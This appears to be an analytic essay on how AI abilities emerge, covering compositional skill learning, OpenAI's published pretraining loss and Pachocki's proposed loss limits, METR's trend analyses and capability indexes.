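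When a task needs several skills, the ability to do it can seem to appear suddenly even if each skill is learned gradually. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained an image generator on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training pictures covered four of the eight combinations. After about 20 passes through the data, the network learned to draw combinations that differed from a training picture in one property. It suddenly learned to draw the small blue triangle, which differed from every training picture in at least two properties, after about 40 passes.

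The researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. This is the same arithmetic as the p^L scoring argument, but each factor is a separate skill instead of another token. They also calculated what happens if a network has a fixed chance p of learning each skill at every step and never forgets one. After t steps, it has all n skills with probability

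(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

The table takes p to be 10%.

| Training steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 41% | 65% | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| All of three skills | 7% | 28% | 68% | 88% | 96% |
| All of ten skills | 0.01% | 1.4% | 27% | 65% | 86% |

No skill has a threshold, but success on the ten-skill task stays near zero while most of the learning happens. The number of steps needed grows slowly with the number of skills. A network needs 26 steps for an even chance of having all ten skills, 48 for all 100, and 70 for all 1,000. Since a network with 1,000 skills can combine them in an enormous number of ways, it could gain a great many new abilities within a short time.

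An average of the three probabilities would have risen smoothly, and Okawa and colleagues call such an average deceptive. I think they are right when the task is to draw a small blue triangle, since a small red one would be a failure. But multiplication explains less of their result than the name suggests. The network kept drawing the triangle in red until late in training, so most of the delay came from learning colour slowly. A likely reason is the small share of blue in the training pictures.

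This account is useful in practice because, when a network fails a task, researchers can test each skill separately, find the one it learns most slowly and give it more examples of that skill. The account doesn't require a particular pattern of frequencies in the data, but it assumes that the skills are independent and that a network that has learned them all can combine them. Okawa and colleagues tested it only on image generators, including one trained on photographs of faces, where the order of learning mostly matched their predictions.

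### How combinations improve with scale

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, asked how much larger a language model must be to use skills in combination. They start from a published formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The 1.61 is the loss due to the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.05, of which 0.44 is avoidable. Making both numbers ten times larger reduces the loss by only 11%, to 1.83, but halves the avoidable part. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's rate of mistakes in understanding is proportional to the avoidable part, so an 11% drop in loss can mean half as many mistakes.

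The theory next links each piece of text to a random set of skills needed to understand it. Because the links are random, failures on a small share of texts can't ruin most of the skills. If each text needs eight skills and the model fails on 10% of texts, the theory's inequality guarantees that, for at least 80% of skills, the model succeeds on at least 69% of the texts that use them. If it fails on 5% of texts, the 69% rises to about 83%. The guarantee is also stronger when texts need more skills. With sixteen skills per text and failures on 10% of texts, it is 76%. The theory therefore predicts that complex writing teaches skills more efficiently than simple writing at the same loss, which none of the other models implies.

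To extend this to pairs of skills, they join texts two at a time. If the model fails on 5% of single texts, it fails on at most 10% of the joined ones. Halving the error rate therefore gives the same guarantee for pairs of skills as single skills had before. Each tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills the model can combine, so three increases take it from single skills to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about 10^32 possible sequences of eight, far more than the 10^13 tokens in a large training set, so the model must handle most of these combinations without having seen them.

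This fits the multiplicative account. If two skills each work 80% of the time independently, both work together 64% of the time. Halving each skill's failure rate raises its success rate to 90% and the pair's to 81%, about the same as a single skill's original rate. Neither calculation produces a threshold in scale, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

The proof doesn't show that a model can use one skill on the result of another, as it must to put a clause inside another clause or reverse a word after translating it. The two skills in a pair can come from different halves of a joined text, so a model can pass by using each one separately. The guarantee also covers only text like the training text.

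In an informal test, Arora and Goyal asked a chatbot for a couple of lines illustrating four skills, including "simple understanding of physics", and it used a sunset for the physics. They report that chatbots did worse with harder or rarer skills. In a later test called Skill-Mix, Yu and colleagues (2024) systematically asked language models to combine several skills in new ways, which comes much closer to testing the claim.

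### Tests on language models since 2025

If smooth loss is a sum of small jumps, splitting it up in the right way should reveal them. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways during training. In both arithmetic and English text, they found groups that improved suddenly, which the average loss had hidden. This supports the central idea of the quantization model, but it doesn't show that everything a network learns comes in jumps, or that frequency determines the order of learning.

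Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested the order in which language models learn tasks. They followed models from four families with different training data through up to a trillion tokens of training. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The 91 tasks included simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running", and composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers counted a task as learned when accuracy passed 80%.

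The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. The quantization model predicts a shared order, but easy tasks would also come first if frequency didn't matter. The agreement was much weaker when the researchers counted a task as learned at a set fraction of each model's own best score.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in three before both. The multiplicative account doesn't allow these 22 reversals, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors. Some of them may be caused by the tests themselves. All three composites that emerged before both parts involved picking out a word's first letter, and that instruction may be clearer to a model inside a longer task. But the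 54 may also include some reversals, because the checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart and ties were counted as the expected order.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would rise during training, using tasks that the model represents internally in a similar way. The predictions were good when they used other composite tasks, but the average error was 13.5 percentage points higher when they used only simple ones. Combining skills therefore seems to require some learning of its own, which is missing from models that multiply success rates or treat skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues had already suggested that skills might depend on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites Skill-It, a method by Chen and colleagues (2023) that uses such dependencies to choose training data.

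A change to the training text could distinguish the models more clearly. Suppose a developer gives a class four times as many properties and adds enough text to keep every existing pair as common per training step as before. In the percolation model, this halves the share of pairs needed to connect the class, so the network should generalise after seeing each pair half as many times. In the quantization model, when a skill appears depends only on how often its own examples occur, so the timing should stay the same.

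## Pretraining loss and new abilities in frontier models

Researchers tested most of these theories on small networks, which they can train many times. Frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, cost too much to train repeatedly. But in November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described which abilities had appeared as the loss fell. Du and colleagues had already reported tipping points of this kind for exam scores. Pachocki's claim covers far larger models and harder abilities, including research mathematics. It also rests on more data than the comparison between apes and humans, although all 13 models come from one developer.

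### Which abilities appeared at which loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large amount of text. If so, the network's average prediction error should be a good guide to progress. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists his values for this error, and the table adds the perplexity for each, assuming natural logarithms.

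| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Usable chains of thought |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Large advances in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further important abilities, not yet known |

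These small differences compound over a passage because they apply to every token. On a passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text a probability about 3.3 million times as high as a model with a loss of 0.91. At a perplexity of 2, which falls within the last window, the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as someone guessing a coin toss, but nothing special is known to happen at that value.

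The mathematical results are the most striking. Pachocki reports that soon after OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single company chat thread. Steady improvement could produce this apparent threshold. A list of open problems leaves out everything mathematicians have already solved, so a model that gets steadily better at mathematics will score zero on it until it can do something they haven't managed. It may then solve many problems of similar difficulty in quick succession. Vocabulary growth speeds up in McMurray's model for the same reason.

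A set of problems ranging from school exercises to research would show whether mathematical ability itself improved faster near 0.76. The threshold may also be higher than 0.76, because a model at 0.77 might have solved the same problems if OpenAI had used one.

### Why other laboratories can't use the same numbers

OpenAI measured the loss on part of its own source code that it had kept out of training. Other laboratories don't have this code, and the loss on one kind of text doesn't translate into the loss on another. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 is therefore not comparable to the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found.

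A model's loss also depends on its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 910. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.91. If the other's splits it into 950, its loss is 0.96. Researchers can avoid this discrepancy by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead.

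The same problem may affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Its larger vocabulary generally results in fewer tokens, so an uncorrected graph would understate progress after GPT-4.

Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of the loss is unavoidable, like the 1.61 in Arora and Goyal's formula. If the minimum on OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable loss. If the minimum is 0.30, the same reduction removes only 13%. Equal reductions in loss may therefore improve understanding by very different amounts, and a small reduction could matter more as a model approaches the minimum.

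### Loss began to fall much faster in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, plotted the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the speed-up is between four and ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

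The first line doesn't fit the early years very well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out about a year apart, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them. At the line's rate of 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. Most of the early progress therefore came at the start, followed by a long flat stretch. The rate in 2026 is only about twice as fast as the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

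A forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend. OpenAI would take less than five months to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at a decline of 0.156 a year, but 2.7 years at 0.022 a year.

The bend may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about this, and that OpenAI admits the set of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the measurement explains the bend. The new tokenizer can't be the whole explanation, because it arrived in 2024. It could make the years before 2026 look too flat, but it would not make the loss fall faster in 2026.

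Developers may also have trained recent models on more code, which would improve their predictions of code more than their general ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, provides some evidence against this. He measured the loss of models whose parameters anyone can download on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three losses were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which he used. He didn't test OpenAI's models, though, so they could still be an exception.

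Another explanation is that OpenAI made several delayed improvements at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, writes that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, brought together two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then quickly trained larger models with computing power it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be enough time for this, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw doesn't claim this definitely happened, but considers it the explanation to accept unless someone offers a better one.

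The backlog explanation fits the dates well. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is used up. If AI systems are instead now speeding up AI research, the fast rate should continue or increase. A few months of data after the bend aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic's own loss curve, published in December, provides a partial check. METR says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different data, so their values aren't directly comparable. But a similar change in both curves would be a strange coincidence if the bend came only from OpenAI's small set of code.

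### Large gains with almost no change in loss

If pretraining loss alone determined a model's abilities, models with the same loss should have the same abilities. OpenAI's models can be used to test this because, according to Mowshowitz, their loss changed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index, the ECI, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The table compares changes in the index with changes in loss. The scores in the last row come from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) and are slightly further apart than those in Epoch AI's table.

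| Models compared | Change in log-perplexity | Index scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About −0.08 | 118.6 and 125.8 | 7 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | Little | 125.8 and 152.0 | 26 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Almost none | 127 and 149 | 22 |

GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a range from 115 to 133, but the top of that range is well below 149, the bottom of GPT-5.2's range. So OpenAI's models gained much more on the index while their loss was nearly constant than when it fell by 0.08.

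Most of the gain came in a short time. Between GPT-4 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, the index rose by only 4 points in 20 months. A month later OpenAI released o1, which scored 142.3, 12 points higher. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of thought before they answer. This training doesn't change the published loss, because developers measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki says that reasoning in a chain of thought doesn't reduce perplexity (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

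Mowshowitz describes GPT-4.5 as the exception to the flat stretch because it was a larger model with stronger pretraining. It scored 137.2, above GPT-4o but well below o1, which had come out two months earlier. Better prediction improved GPT-4.5's score, but by less than reinforcement learning had improved o1's.

These comparisons rule out the simplest version of Pachocki's account, in which each ability appears at its own level of loss. A weaker version could still be true, in which a model needs a low enough loss before reinforcement learning can teach it certain things. Pachocki describes GPT-4's chains of thought as the starting point for reasoning models. To test the weaker version, a developer could give the same reinforcement learning to models with losses of, say, 0.99, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.87. If 0.91 is a threshold, the first two should gain little and the last two a lot.

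Ivanov's results come closest to such a test, though his models also differ in their reinforcement learning. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and tried to predict their index scores from their loss before reinforcement learning and their release date. A straight-line formula, with no threshold at any particular loss, accounted for 90% of the variation. But the index averages many benchmarks, so it could rise smoothly even if individual abilities appeared suddenly.

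The same formula separates progress in pretraining from other progress. If two models have the same loss but were released a year apart, it predicts that the later one will score 6.9 points higher. The best downloadable reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that (52%, range 35% to 75%) would have happened without any fall in loss. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models gained 9.6 points a year at nearly constant loss, although much of that came from the single step to reasoning models.

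### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

This matters for policy because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits on loss. No developer would train a model below a certain loss until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI systems, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's loss curve and several objections. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models on measures such as the ECI, while their loss hardly changed. OpenAI's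 record shows the same pattern, so it doesn't seem peculiar to one company.

A limit would also change what developers do. Lorica summarises two of Anthropic's concerns: laboratories would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways of training. Ivanov estimates that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his results for downloadable models apply to the best closed ones. He isn't sure they do, especially if a limit pushed developers to put all their effort into the remaining methods.

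Developers could also make a model's loss misleadingly high. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any test text that contains the letter, but it can be as capable as any other model. Real attempts would be subtler. Pachocki proposes limits that also use other measurements, which accounts for some of these problems.

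### Why the capability indexes didn't bend in 2026

If lower loss brings new abilities, the sudden fall in loss in 2026 should have made the capability indexes rise faster. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, changed slope at that time. In December 2026, three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a short research note, which METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports.

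They propose that models differ in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many tokens to work towards an answer. Models can write as much as they need when tested for the indexes, so their scores depend on both abilities, whereas the loss measures only the first. In an invented example, better prediction adds 2 points to the index each year before 2026, and better use of tokens adds 12. In 2026, prediction adds 9 and the use of tokens adds 5. The total is still 14, although the contribution from prediction has more than quadrupled.

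The explanation is plausible, but it requires progress from reinforcement learning to slow down just as progress from pretraining speeds up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from one to the other. Otherwise the timing would be a coincidence. A simpler possibility is that lower loss raises benchmark scores too little to see over a few months. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the index rose 7 points as loss fell by 0.08. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 14 points a year, which should be visible before long, but not necessarily in the first few models.

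Researchers could test METR's explanation by giving old and new models the same questions with a strict limit on how much they may write. If better prediction caused the newer models' gains, scores under this limit should start rising faster in 2026, even though the ordinary index doesn't.

### The trends that did change slope

The broad measures of ability had changed slope much earlier, around the time that reasoning models appeared.

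| Measure | Date of the change | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | April 2024 | 90% faster |
| METR's time horizons | October 2024 | 40% faster |
| WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark | None found | None found |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | February 2026 | About 7 times as fast |

These dates are approximate because they come from fitting lines to scattered points. The index's slope changes five months before o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models in the data. Epoch AI doesn't attribute the change to reinforcement learning alone, because developers also began giving models more computing power to answer questions. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 shows no change because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

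A trend for the best models can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the slope of the index roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 but for Anthropic only in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's change to AI agents helping with its research, but nobody explained OpenAI's change that way, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies made the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, the change came from a new method and would happen only once per company, so we shouldn't expect the slope to keep doubling.

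METR's time horizons measure progress on a scale that is easier to interpret. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took on average. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in 50% of attempts. In METR's original estimate, horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. For models from 2024 onwards, the doubling time was about 3.5 months, or roughly 10-fold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with harder tasks, which gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, according to KIberblick.

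The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error wouldn't change the doubling time, because horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours would become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which still double at each step. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task, for instance if METR had given the hardest tasks to the most skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

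A steady trend in time horizons implies that the chance of completing any single task changes gradually. Suppose a model with a horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability h/(h + t). The table shows this probability for an eight-hour task.

| Time horizon in hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the task | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

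With a doubling every 3.6 months, going from 11% to 80% takes 18 months. This is a crossover, but people who use AI might experience it as sudden, since they may ignore a system that succeeds one time in three and rely on one that succeeds four times in five.

Tasks can also be hard for reasons other than length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The average trend therefore doesn't predict when models will be able to do a particular task that a computer can't check.

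### Naming a threshold before a model reaches it

Abilities are easy to match to losses once they have appeared, because loss mostly falls from one generation of models to the next. A list of abilities in order of date will therefore also be roughly in order of loss, and it would look almost as convincing with release dates or spending in place of loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on Pachocki's scale.

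Pachocki's one forecast is that further important abilities will appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. But he says he doesn't know which ones, and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. OpenAI's models have gained important abilities throughout the past four years, whether or not their loss was falling, so it would be surprising if none appeared in that range. The forecast is useful as a warning, but if it came true, that would be only weak evidence that loss determines when abilities appear.

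A testable forecast would name the ability, the pretraining loss, the later training and the standard for success. For example, Pachocki could predict that, if two models have had the same reinforcement learning, METR's staff will find at least half of the evaluations useful when the model that designed them has a loss below 0.70, and almost none when its loss is above 0.74. The prediction would be wrong if a model at 0.69 failed or one at 0.75 succeeded.

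Snell and colleagues (2024) used their finding about fine-tuning to make forecasts of this kind for smaller models. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, measured how far this moved the point at which scores rose above chance, and extended the trend back to models with no fine-tuning. In some cases they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. Their tests included MMLU and mathematical word problems, where small models' ordinary scores do not show that a rise is coming. A factor of four is small, but it is a big improvement on the MMLU results from 2022, which located the rise only to within a 30- to 50-fold range.

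Snell and colleagues chose tasks on which larger models were already known to succeed. This let them check the method, but it also meant they knew the ability would appear. Someone forecasting a new ability has to consider that it may never appear.

Researchers usually predict benchmark scores in two steps, first predicting the loss from the training budget and then the score from the loss. An error in the first step carries over into the second. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts scores directly from the budget, keeping the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. On several popular benchmarks, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law, and the direct method extrapolated better than the two-step method.

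This is the same kind of curve that Hu and colleagues used, so it may also underestimate progress on some tasks. The good results on popular benchmarks are consistent with the estimate that only 39% of tasks improve reliably, because researchers tend to keep using benchmarks with predictable scores. According to KIberblick, researchers at Google DeepMind have shown that a lower perplexity doesn't always mean a better model, which is another reason to predict benchmark scores directly.

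All these methods need a test for the ability and at least one model that sometimes passes it or can learn to. Research mathematics would have been a good ability to try them on. OpenAI had models with losses from 0.99 to below 0.8. It could have measured how often each model solved problems of increasing difficulty, with thousands of attempts per problem, and then predicted what a model with a loss of 0.76 would solve. It could do the same now for the abilities that worry it most, such as improving the algorithms that train AI systems, and publish the predictions before any of its models reaches a loss of 0.70.
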